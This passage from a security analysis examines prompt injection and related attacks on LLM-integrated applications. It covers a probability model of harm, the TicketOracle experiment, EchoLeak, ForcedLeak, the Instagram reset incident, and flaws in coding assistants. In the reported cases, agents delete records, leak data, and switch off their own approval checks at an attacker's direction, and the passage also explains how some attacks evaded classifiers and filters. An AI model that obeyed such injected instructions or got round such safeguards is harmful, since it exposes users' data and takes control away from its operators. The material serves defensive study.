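The paper marks 33 of 36 cases for privilege escalation, which it equates with jailbreaking, but the labels in that column suggest that jailbreaking was less common. Only two cases are labelled as role-play jailbreaks. Twelve are labelled as control bypasses, ten as instruction overrides, and nine have various other labels. The remaining three have no label.

In an instruction override, the model follows the attacker's instructions in place of the developer's. The action may be routine, such as searching a mailbox or opening a web address, and the model might do the same for its owner. Some of the other labels, such as "approval bypass", seem to describe a gap in the surrounding software more than a change in the model's behaviour. One of the nine is clearly a jailbreak, an attack that drew forbidden words as patterns of characters to get harmful content.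 That makes three obvious jailbreaks in the narrow sense of overcoming a refusal. There may be more among the control bypasses, since that label is broad enough to include them.

The table therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that jailbreaking, in this narrow sense, is the main way into business systems. To settle the question, researchers would have to send each model the same request without the persuasive wording and see whether it refused.

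A report from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, may suggest the opposite. According to SoftwareSeni, a software company, Unit 42 examined indirect injections in real deployments in March 2026, and 85% of the techniques were jailbreaks based on social engineering, which manipulates the model with the kinds of pretext that work on people. The figure suggests that attackers often expect resistance and write their text to overcome it. It doesn't show how often the models would have refused a plain request, or how often the attacks worked.

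Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's experts voted prompt injection the top risk, although it would fall outside the top ten by raw number of incidents. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of OWASP's ranking, and the 6,639 incidents it could classify counted for one quarter. OWASP says prompt injection has fewer recorded incidents because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but difficult to check, because the databases don't record failed attacks.

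The votes and the incidents matched much more closely on excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. It is the confused deputy problem seen from the owner's side, and it can cause damage whether the model was jailbroken, followed an injected instruction or made a mistake.

### Four premises and their probabilities

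The argument that a manipulated model can harm the business that runs it has four premises:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
2. The model complies, meaning that it produces the output the attacker wants.
3. Something is set up to act on that output.
4. No independent check stops the action.

An attempt to trigger an action the attacker has no authority to take succeeds if and only if all four premises hold. Jailbreaking affects only the second premise, and it matters there only when a safeguard would otherwise have made the model refuse. The third and fourth premises concern the application around the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in the same deliberately vulnerable application and found large differences between them, which suggests that the model's behaviour and the application's design both matter.

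The first premise covers stored memory as well as messages and documents. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a scenario in which a forged web request writes malicious text to an assistant's memory, and the model reads it only in a later session. In the third premise, the "something" may be a person, such as a customer who trusts a link in the assistant's reply.

When an outsider uses a jailbroken model of their own, the first and third premises are trivially true, because the attacker types the request and acts on the answer. Success then depends only on whether the model complies and whether the target's ordinary defences stop the resulting attack.

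The same argument can be written as a product of probabilities. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(comply | reach) × P(act | reach and comply) × P(unstopped | reach, comply and act)

Each factor is calculated only from the attempts that got through all the earlier steps, so the formula is exact even if the steps influence one another. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in a ticket so that the assistant will email customer data to an outside address. With invented numbers, the software retrieves the ticket in half of the attempts (0.5), and the model then complies one time in five (0.2). In 90% of those cases, the model produces a valid request that the mail system is ready to carry out (0.9). A separate check on outgoing mail misses one in ten of these requests (0.1).

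0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009

About nine attempts in 1,000 succeed. The next table lowers one factor at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text reaches the model half as often | 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| The model complies one time in 20 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.00225 |
| The mail system acts on only 30% of the outputs | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.003 |
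| The check misses one request in 100 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.0009 |

Halving any factor halves the result, but a business can reduce some factors further than others. Training might make compliance rare, but nobody can currently promise that it will never happen. A business can bring the third factor to zero for this attack by disconnecting the mail system, but then the assistant can't send mail. If a company has no check, the fourth factor is 1 and the probability rises tenfold to 0.09. The coffee-machine company is close to that position, since no employee approves the assistant's actions.

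OWASP advises businesses to design the rest of the system assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under that assumption, the second factor in the formula is 1, and the result is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. A business that can't accept that figure is relying on the model to refuse.

Measuring each factor separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake. Suppose the check on outgoing mail is a second language model, and it misses 10% of attacks in a general test. The attacks that reach it in this system have already got past one model, and similar wording may get past another. If it misses 40% of those, the probability of harm is 0.036, four times the original estimate. Brodt and colleagues raise the same concern about defences that require several agents to agree, which remain vulnerable when the agents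 fail together.

As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. At the original rate of 0.009 per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The stricter check in the last row of the table lowers that chance to about 9%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is more realistic for a model than for a fixed rule. A rule that lets the assistant send mail only to the address on a customer's order will block the same forbidden request every time. But if the rule has a gap, an attacker who finds it can also use it every time.

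## Unauthorised access through a company's own assistant

Ordinary business software checks each request for data against the permissions of the person making it. If a customer logged in to a web shop changes the order number in the address bar to that of someone else's order, the shop sees that the order belongs to another customer and shows an error. If an assistant uses a shared service account and the company adds no such check, anyone who can send messages to the assistant may be able to read any data the assistant can read.

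### An order lookup with five missing checks

Suppose a man wants the home address of a woman who bought a machine from the coffee-machine company, and he knows her order number. He opens a ticket from his own email address, signs it with her name and asks where the company delivered the machine. The request looks like normal support work, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse it.

| Step | What happens | Missing check |
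|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | The software accepts the name in the message | Proof that the sender is the customer, such as a login |
| Retrieval | The software searches everyone's past tickets and copies the woman's earlier messages into the context window | A filter that limits the search to tickets the sender may read |
| Tool call | The model requests the order by its number, and the software passes the request on | A comparison between the order's owner and the verified sender |
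| Database query | The service account reads the record | A limit on which customers' records the account can read for this request |
| Reply | The software sends the address to the man | A rule that personal details go only to the contact address on file |

These checks partly depend on one another. If the software has wrongly identified the man as the customer, checking who owns the order will not expose the error. The filter on retrieval is necessary even if the database is well protected, since old tickets also contain names and addresses.

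Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests of companies' customer-service chatbots by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. Some of the chatbots did not properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could pass for a customer by forging an email's sender address. A few weekends of such tests earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

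A missing ownership check is called an insecure direct object reference. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a case, published by Sumit Shah in November 2025, in which a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The order numbers had a predictable prefix and six digits, which allowed only a million combinations. The chatbot did not limit how many orders a visitor could look up.

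### Queries and web requests written by a model

The coffee-machine company's order lookup is a fixed query with a gap for the order number. Some businesses let the model write the whole query, so people can ask questions the developers did not anticipate. Parameterised queries are not enough in that case, because the model writes the structure of the command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore recommend limits in the application and the database, such as a read-only database account.

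They draw on a 2025 study by Rodrigo Pedro and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of a chatbot with access to every table. That chatbot could also run any kind of SQL statement, and an attacker could plant text in the database. For example, a planted record could make the chatbot tell later visitors that there were no job postings. Rules in the system prompt against destructive statements did not reliably prevent attacks.

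Similar techniques failed when Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried them on newer models. Simply telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. But the researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so the result is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

A model can also expose a company's internal network. Servers can often reach addresses that outsiders cannot, such as an administration page that accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. If the assistant has a tool for fetching web addresses, an attacker can try to make the model request an internal address, an attack called server-side request forgery. The internal page may not require a password, because its designers assumed that only trusted software could reach it.

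Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight classes of web flaw that an attacker can reach through a model. They found documented examples of five and constructed the other three by analogy.

| Flaw | How an attacker reaches it through a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The model writes a database query that serves the attacker | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | The model's answer contains a script, and a reader's browser runs it | Documented |
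| Template injection | The server treats the model's answer as a page template and evaluates expressions in it | Documented |
| Command injection | The model adds an operating-system command to a tool's settings | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference | The model requests a record by its number, and nothing checks who owns it | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser write to the assistant's memory | Constructed |
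| XML external entity injection | The model writes a document that makes the program reading it open a private file | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | The model gives an internal address to a tool that fetches it | Constructed, then tested |

Template injection and command injection can let an attacker run code on the server. Most of the others expose or change data.

### The TicketOracle experiment

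To test server-side request forgery, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a web application with an assistant that answers questions about concerts. The model had one tool, which fetched any web address and returned the start of the response. The tool could connect to an administration interface on the same machine that outsiders could not reach. That interface could list, create and delete users and events.

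The simulated attacker had no login, and could only chat with the assistant and post reviews of events. The researchers assumed that this person knew about the tool and could guess common addresses for administration pages. They tested five scenarios:

- In port probing, the attacker uses the assistant to find out which services are running on the server.
- In a data leak, the assistant fetches user records and repeats them in its reply.
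- In an unauthorised change, the assistant requests an address that alters data, for example by deleting a user.
- A blind change has the same effect, but the server sends back an empty response. The researchers confirmed these attacks from a log file.
- In the planted-review scenario, the attacker hides instructions in a concert review, and the assistant reads them when another user asks about that concert.

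The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario on seven models in April 2026. They also tested a second version of TicketOracle, whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. These rules stopped all direct attacks on every model. The table gives the number of successes out of ten and includes direct attacks only for the version without the rules.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Unauthorised change | Blind change | Planted review, no rules | Planted review, with rules |
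|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rules, the direct attacks succeeded in all 40 trials on Llama 3.3 and in none on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Resistance to one attack did not reliably predict resistance to another. GPT-oss never disclosed user records in the direct test, but it made the unauthorised change every time. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 were vulnerable to nearly every direct attack, but neither followed the instructions in the planted review.

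The planted review succeeded against Llama 3.3 six times without the rules and ten times with them, but the attack had also changed. For the version with rules, the researchers added text to the review claiming that the list of permitted addresses now included the internal one. The increase may be due to that text, to the rules or to chance. Still, the result shows that a written list of permitted addresses may not stop a model from requesting others.

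### Is the flaw in the application or the model?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the flaw usually lies in the application, and that the model affects how often an attack succeeds. The experiment supports the claim about the model well, because the application stayed the same while the results ranged from no successes to complete success.

It does not test the first half, because the researchers deliberately built TicketOracle without a check on internal addresses and did not run a version with one in its code. Even so, if the tool had accepted only an event's number and the application's own code had built the address, the model could not have used the tool to reach the administration interface. A password on that interface would also have stopped these attacks, as long as the assistant did not have it.

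The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are not enough evidence that a business could safely leave the flaw in place. Even if the trials had been independent, no successes in ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26% for that scenario. They weren't independent, because the researchers ran all ten in one conversation. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the researchers repeated the request, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. A real attacker could start a new conversation each time or change the wording.

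The scoring may also have missed some harm. Except in the blind scenario, an attack counted as a success only if the model made the request and repeated the result in its reply. If a model deleted a user but didn't mention it, the trial would count as a failure.

The conclusion fits the order lookup and the internal web requests, where a programmer can identify the missing check. It is harder to apply to an assistant that works for one employee and reads only what that employee may read. An attacker's text can make such an assistant send the employee's data elsewhere even when every permission check passes.

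### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for this danger. An attacker may be able to steal data if an assistant combines three capabilities:

1. It has access to private data.
2. It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could transmit data.

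Each of these is often useful by itself. An assistant that summarises an employee's mail has the first two, since the mailbox contains private messages and anyone can send an email to it. The third can be easy to overlook, because even a web address can include extra text, which the server that receives the request can record. If an assistant's answer contains an image whose address includes a customer's phone number, displaying the image sends that number to whoever runs the server.

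Willison had seen flaws of this kind in more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. Willison argues that filters for malicious instructions are not enough, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He therefore advises removing one of the three capabilities, and thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

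That is difficult for an assistant that talks to strangers. When the man in the earlier example asks for an address, his ticket is the untrusted content and the reply can carry data out of the company. The coffee-machine company can't remove either without closing its support desk to the public, but it can restrict the assistant to the records of the verified customer it is dealing with.

The test identifies a possible route for theft but does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed, which can differ greatly between models, as TicketOracle showed. It also covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete an account or change a password may not need a way to send data out.

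### Four disclosed cases

Two of the best-known cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents, and Salesforce Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records. In a third case, the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer's chatbot with permission, which is known as a red-team exercise. The fourth, from 2026, involved Instagram's support assistant.

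| | EchoLeak (Copilot) | ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | Quarkslab's exercise | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email from any sender | A public form for sales enquiries | A chat from an ordinary user's account | A chat with the support assistant |
| Authority misused | The employee's access to company data | The agent's access to customer records | An administrator's login session | The power to send password resets |
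| What was reachable | Mail, files and chats that Copilot retrieved | Contact details, sales information and internal messages | The whole platform | The account and sometimes linked accounts |
| Fix | Microsoft changed its own servers | Salesforce blocked untrusted destinations and secured an expired domain | Quarkslab advised cleaning the model's output and checking who may open a conversation | Meta turned off the tool and removed the faulty code |
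| Known exploitation | None | None reported | Only the authorised test | Up to 20,225 accounts |
| Refusal to overcome | None reported, but the email evaded a classifier | None reported | None reported | None reported |

EchoLeak is therefore a jailbreak only in the broad sense of getting past any safeguard. Willison warns that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection often ignore both, because they see jailbreaking as a way to make a model say something embarrassing and consider that the model provider's problem.

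**EchoLeak.** Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sold protection for AI applications, reported this flaw in Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got Copilot to read their email. They wrote a long message covering many ordinary workplace subjects, so that the retrieval step would select part of it when an employee asked Copilot about one of them. The employee had to ask such a question, but did not have to open the message or click on anything.

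*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got past three controls. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every link format, so the attack used a format it missed to insert an image that the employee's browser would load automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the stolen data went out through that service.

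Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so a check on the employee's permissions would not have stopped the attack. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company made the model use internal data without the user's consent. A company would need rules about where information may go as well as who may read it. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knew, customers could not have prevented the attack through their own settings.

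Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The fix was in place in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw outside the research. They call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, which is an overstatement if it implies a real theft.

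The security company Noma reported a flaw called ForcedLeak to Salesforce in July 2025. As The Hacker News (2025) explains, businesses can put a form on their website that turns a visitor's enquiry into a sales lead. An attacker could write instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the Agentforce agent to process the lead, it also followed the attacker's instructions to look up customer records and send them out in a request for an image. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists customers' contact details, internal communications and information about pending sales among the data at risk.

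Salesforce restricted where the data could go, but its list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The company regained control of the domain and made its agents check destinations against a list of trusted addresses. It described this check as a defence for use "after a successful prompt injection". The fix removed one part of the trifecta, but an attacker's instructions could still reach the model.

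Starting from an ordinary user's account, Quarkslab took over an administrator's account on a customer's live system. It published the details using a laboratory copy, a fictional medical assistant. When asked, the model would include web code in its answer, and the page ran the code instead of displaying it as text. This affected only the testers' own conversation at first, but the system did not check who owned a conversation, so the code would also run for another user who followed a link to it. The code could then copy that user's session cookie, the small file that keeps a person logged in, and send it to the attacker. If an administrator clicked the link once, the attacker could take over the whole platform.

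Giving the assistant fewer permissions would not have prevented this, because the attacker ended up with the administrator's permissions. The case supports Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view of where the flaws usually lie, since the unsafe display, the exposed cookie and the missing ownership check were all faults in the web application. It gives less information about current models, because the original model was no longer available and Quarkslab reproduced its findings in the laboratory with a custom one.

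Meta offered locked-out Instagram users an AI assistant to help them recover their accounts. In the attack described by Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker asked for a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. Hackers reportedly used this method to take valuable short usernames. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, it worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone.

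According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), the attacks ran from 17 April to 31 May, and attackers may have seen data including contact details, dates of birth and direct messages. Meta notified 20,225 people, and this week in security reports at least that many victims. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers the figure an upper bound, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

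Meta said in its breach notice that the assistant "functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the new email address with the one on file. Meta has an interest in presenting the incident as an ordinary bug, but the published attack is consistent with its explanation. The attacker made a plain request, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw. A stricter model might have blocked some of the attacks, but it would also have turned away legitimate users who had lost access to their old mailbox and needed the same change.

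## Remote code execution from model output

A language model's output has no effect on a computer until a program acts on it. For example, the coffee-machine company's assistant might write a command that deletes every file on a server. The files are deleted if the software passes that command to a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands on a computer. If the software only posts the command as a reply to a ticket, the customer gets a strange message and no files are lost. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) notes that remote code execution does not usually apply to a model directly, but can affect a web service that contains one.

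### How output becomes running code

Some applications run a model's code on purpose. Models can be unreliable at calculation, so a developer may have the model write a short program that calculates the answer. Alt and colleagues give the example of a website where visitors type in maths problems and the website runs code the model writes to solve them. If a visitor can get the model to write something else, such as code that encrypts the website's database, the website runs that too. Some tools for analysing spreadsheets work the same way. Developers often build them with a framework, a ready-made library for connecting models to other software, and may add code execution by calling a single function.

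In other applications, the model supplies only a value, but the software inserts that value into code. Microsoft (2026) found a flaw of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for agents. The researchers built an agent that looked up hotels by city. The model supplied the city name, and the framework's default search filter put it into a line of code and ran it. Any code hidden in the name could therefore run too, and one message to the agent was enough to open the calculator program on the machine hosting it.

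Template injection, one of the web flaws listed earlier, also turns a model's answer into code. A template engine fills the gaps in a prepared web page and often evaluates short expressions in it. If an application puts the model's answer into the page before the engine runs, the engine processes the answer as part of the developer's template.

Command tools can have a similar weakness. The coffee-machine company's assistant can't write maintenance scripts, but it fills in their settings. If the script for stuck orders pastes the order number into a shell command, an order number with a second command attached could make the shell run that command too. The company can prevent this by having the script reject any order number that contains anything except digits.

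Coding assistants combine several of these designs. They run on a programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions, read files and web pages that strangers wrote, and routinely edit files and run commands. Many ask for approval before a risky action, but the rules about what needs approval may be in a settings file on the same computer, which the assistant may be able to edit.

### Expected, escaped and unexpected code

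Running a model's code in a sandbox that works is not a flaw in a product. A user who asks a chatbot to draw a chart expects code to run, and even hostile code does little harm if the sandbox contains only that user's files. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes two applications that ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser, where it could not take over the server. However, such pages load slowly the first time and support fewer code libraries.

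An escape happens when the code affects something outside the sandbox. Microsoft found an example in a second part of Semantic Kernel, which runs a model's code in an isolated cloud environment. A helper function copies files from the sandbox to the machine that hosts the agent. The framework's developers had accidentally listed this function among the tools the model could call, and the function did not check where it saved a file. Without breaking the sandbox's isolation, an attacker who influenced the model's tool calls could make the model create a harmful program there and save it to a folder on the host whose programs Windows runs at the next sign-in. The fix removed the function from the model's tools and added a destination check for developers who call it directly.

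The hotel search belongs to a different group, in which code runs where the business has no reason to expect it, such as in a city name. The framework's developers foresaw some of the risk and blocked a list of dangerous terms, but the researchers bypassed the list. Since version 1.39.4, the filter has permitted only a limited set of safe operations.

Microsoft (2026) later described another flaw in AutoGen Studio, also a tool for building agents. The agent could browse untrusted web pages and connect to a privileged service on its own machine, so a page could reach that service through the agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw during development, and the affected part never appeared in a release on Python's public package index.

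A demonstration that a chatbot ran someone's code therefore proves little until one knows where the code ran and what it could reach.

### The LLMSmith study

Liu and colleagues carried out an early systematic search for such flaws. Their tool, LLMSmith, scanned the source code of frameworks for functions that run text as code. It then traced the chain of calls backwards from each of these functions until it reached one that application developers use directly. In LangChain, a popular framework, one such chain led from a feature for asking questions about a spreadsheet to a command that runs any Python code. The longest chain had 12 steps, but the average for each framework was between two and about six.

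The researchers then looked for real applications to test. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 projects. Removing those without a working public website left 24 applications. They found another 27 by searching app directories for similar descriptions, but they could not read the source code for most of these.

The researchers tested in stages because a model can make up the result of a calculation without running any code. Twenty of the 51 applications appeared to run code. Sixteen could connect to outside networks, and 16 allowed remote code execution. The researchers could get continuing control of the server on 14 of these and full administrator rights on four. Another application allowed SQL injection, bringing the total to 17 vulnerable applications.

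Of the 24 applications selected because they used a vulnerable function, 14 had a flaw the researchers could exploit. Of the 27 found by description, three did, so the overall rate of one third can't be generalised to all such applications. The figure for the 27 may be too low, since it is harder to attack an application without seeing its code, and some of them crashed or could not run code. Both figures are for small, often experimental products from the first year after ChatGPT's release.

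An attack on one of these servers could also harm other users. On a local copy of an application, the researchers replaced the answers that other users received. They also changed the application so that it sent them the access keys users typed in.

The study's figures for frameworks changed between versions, but its figures for applications did not. The October 2023 version reports 13 flaws in six frameworks, with seven CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* repeats the count of 13. The later conference version reports 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, with 13 CVE numbers, although its list of flaws names only ten of the frameworks. The seven extra flaws apparently come from newly added frameworks and, in one case, from a way round an earlier fix.

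CVE numbers are also an unreliable way to count vulnerabilities. Three vulnerable functions in LangChain share one number. A flaw in Vanna, a tool that turns questions into database queries, has two because the software security company JFrog and the study's first author, Tong Liu, found it independently.

Seven of the 16 applications with remote code execution ran the attacker's code without any special technique, and two required a way round restrictions on the code. The other seven required what the researchers call an "LLM escape", which overcomes either the model's safety training or the distracting effect of a long system prompt. So at most seven of the 16 attacks, and probably fewer, needed a jailbreak to overcome a refusal.

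### Which flaws need a model?

Many flaws in AI software have little to do with a model's answers. For example, a program may run hidden code while loading a model file, before the model produces any output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates these flaws from those in which the model has to take part. It cites an earlier collection of 1,229 flaws, only 11 of which needed the model to take part.

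They began with 230 open-source components that a bug bounty platform for AI software lists as targets, and found 2,888 published flaws linked to them. Five researchers read the reports and classified 116 flaws as relevant. In 41 of these, which they call LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, an attack works only if a model generates something, makes a decision or produces output that other software then handles unsafely. The other 75, called LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, are in software built around models, but an attacker can exploit them without involving the model. The researchers named the resulting dataset LiLCVE.

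Ma and colleagues then tested how well AI could repair the flaws. They combined five repair tools with four models and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every test attack and kept the software's normal functions working. The last column of the table pools the results they report for all 20 combinations.

| How the model takes part | Flaws | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | 34% |
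| A database runs a query that the model wrote | 7 | 12% |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in its settings for a privileged action | 7 | 10% |
| A page displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | 8% |
| Software handles structured output, such as a tool call, unsafely | 3 | 55% |

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and 36.6% of those that don't. On the first group, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged about 10%, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged about 36%. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41. Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates are a better guide to which flaws are hard to repair than to what AI can now repair.

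Patches often kept the software working but left part of the attack possible. Others stopped the attack but broke something useful. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, a query written by the model could create files on the server. One repair tool banned certain words in queries, which also blocked harmless queries containing those words. The developers instead configured the database to block the dangerous operation, however the query was worded.

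The gap between the two groups may partly reflect the size of the fixes. Developers changed a median of 43 lines to fix flaws that need a model and 14 to fix the others. Ma and colleagues also found that 51.2% of the flaws that need a model were rated critical, a higher share than among the others, but the size of the difference is inconsistent between their abstract and main text.

The researchers tested the repairs by replaying harmful outputs to the patched software rather than using a live model to attack it. They checked only whether the software handled those outputs safely, and did not study whether an attacker can get a model to produce them.

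### Flaws in coding assistants

GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code in editors such as Visual Studio and VS Code. It normally asked the user to confirm before it ran a command. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how an experimental setting turned off all these confirmations, and how Copilot could edit the project file that contained this setting. Instructions planted in source code or a web page could therefore make Copilot turn off the confirmations and then run commands on the programmer's computer.

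Microsoft published the flaw in August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773. Its CVE entry, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), classes it as command injection with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022 as fixed. CISA noted no known exploitation at the time. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warned more generally that instructions planted in a chat could lead to code execution without the user's explicit consent.

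CurXecute was a flaw in Cursor, another code editor with a built-in assistant. Cursor can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a settings file lists the programs that provide those tools. The assistant needed the user's approval to edit this file but not to create it. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), if the file did not exist yet, planted instructions could make the assistant create it and run the attacker's code without approval. Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak, discovered the flaw, which had a severity score of 8.6. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9.

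Requiring approval for every change would not have been enough to protect against a group of flaws from 2026. In *GhostApproval*, the security company Wiz tested six coding assistants with symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to a different file. Wiz prepared a code repository (a project folder that programmers can download) in which a link to a sensitive file looked like an ordinary settings file. An assistant that followed the repository's instructions would write to the sensitive file, which could give an attacker remote access to the computer without a password.

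In several of the products, the approval prompt showed only the harmless name, so the user could not tell from it what they were approving. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the change to disk and then offered to undo it, by which time the attacker could already have access. Augment did not ask for approval.

| Product | Response, according to Wiz |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
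| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Augment | Acknowledged, no fix at publication |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged, no fix at publication |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Rejected as outside the company's threat model |

Anthropic argued that users have to confirm that they trust a folder before starting Claude Code in it, and that the user in this case had also approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt conceals what the user is consenting to. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, calls it an unsettled design question whether a tool should protect its users from a deceptive project.

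Wiz has the better argument. A user can reasonably trust a project enough to open it and still want to know which file an assistant is about to change, and the software can find the true destination more easily than the user can. Anthropic seems to have agreed in practice. It told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 in its findings, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

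More than a year after the Copilot fix, Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reports similar flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. Malicious pages could steal credentials and get agents to turn off their own safeguards.

Some attacks on coding assistants depend much less on what the model writes. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that let the settings of a downloaded repository run commands through seven agents. Four of the flaws had no fix at publication. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, in which four agents requested a reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could exploit this to run code without any action by the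 user.

### Would a perfectly refusing model have helped?

A model that refused every request it recognised as harmful would have stopped some of these attacks, but it could still carry out harmful requests it didn't recognise.

| Case | Would perfect refusal have prevented it? | What fixed or would fix the application |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, hotel search | Probably, because code is conspicuous in a city name | Allow only safe operations in the filter |
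| Semantic Kernel, sandbox escape | Only if the model recognised the program or its destination as dangerous | Remove the copying function from the model's tools |
| Copilot | Only if the model realised that the user had not asked for the change | Require a person's approval for changes to the settings |
| CurXecute | Only if the model realised that the user had not asked for the new file | Require approval to create the file as well as to edit it |
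| GhostApproval | In some products, where the model had noticed the link | Show the true destination and wait for approval |
| Plugin4Shell | No, because the attack did not need the model to comply | Verify the plugin's code |

The main difficulty in the Copilot and Cursor cases is that a request to change a setting or connect a new tool is harmful only when it comes from someone other than the programmer, who may have good reasons to make it. Refusing every such request would make the assistant less useful. To refuse only the harmful ones, the model would have to identify whose instruction it was following, which current models cannot reliably do.

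GhostApproval shows a different weakness. When Wiz tested Claude Code, Augment and Amazon Q, it found that the model had identified the link or the real file in its written reasoning, yet the assistant still made the edit or asked for approval under the harmless name. A more cautious model could have stopped once it had identified the link or file. A model that doesn't check what the file name points to would treat the request as an ordinary update to a project's settings.

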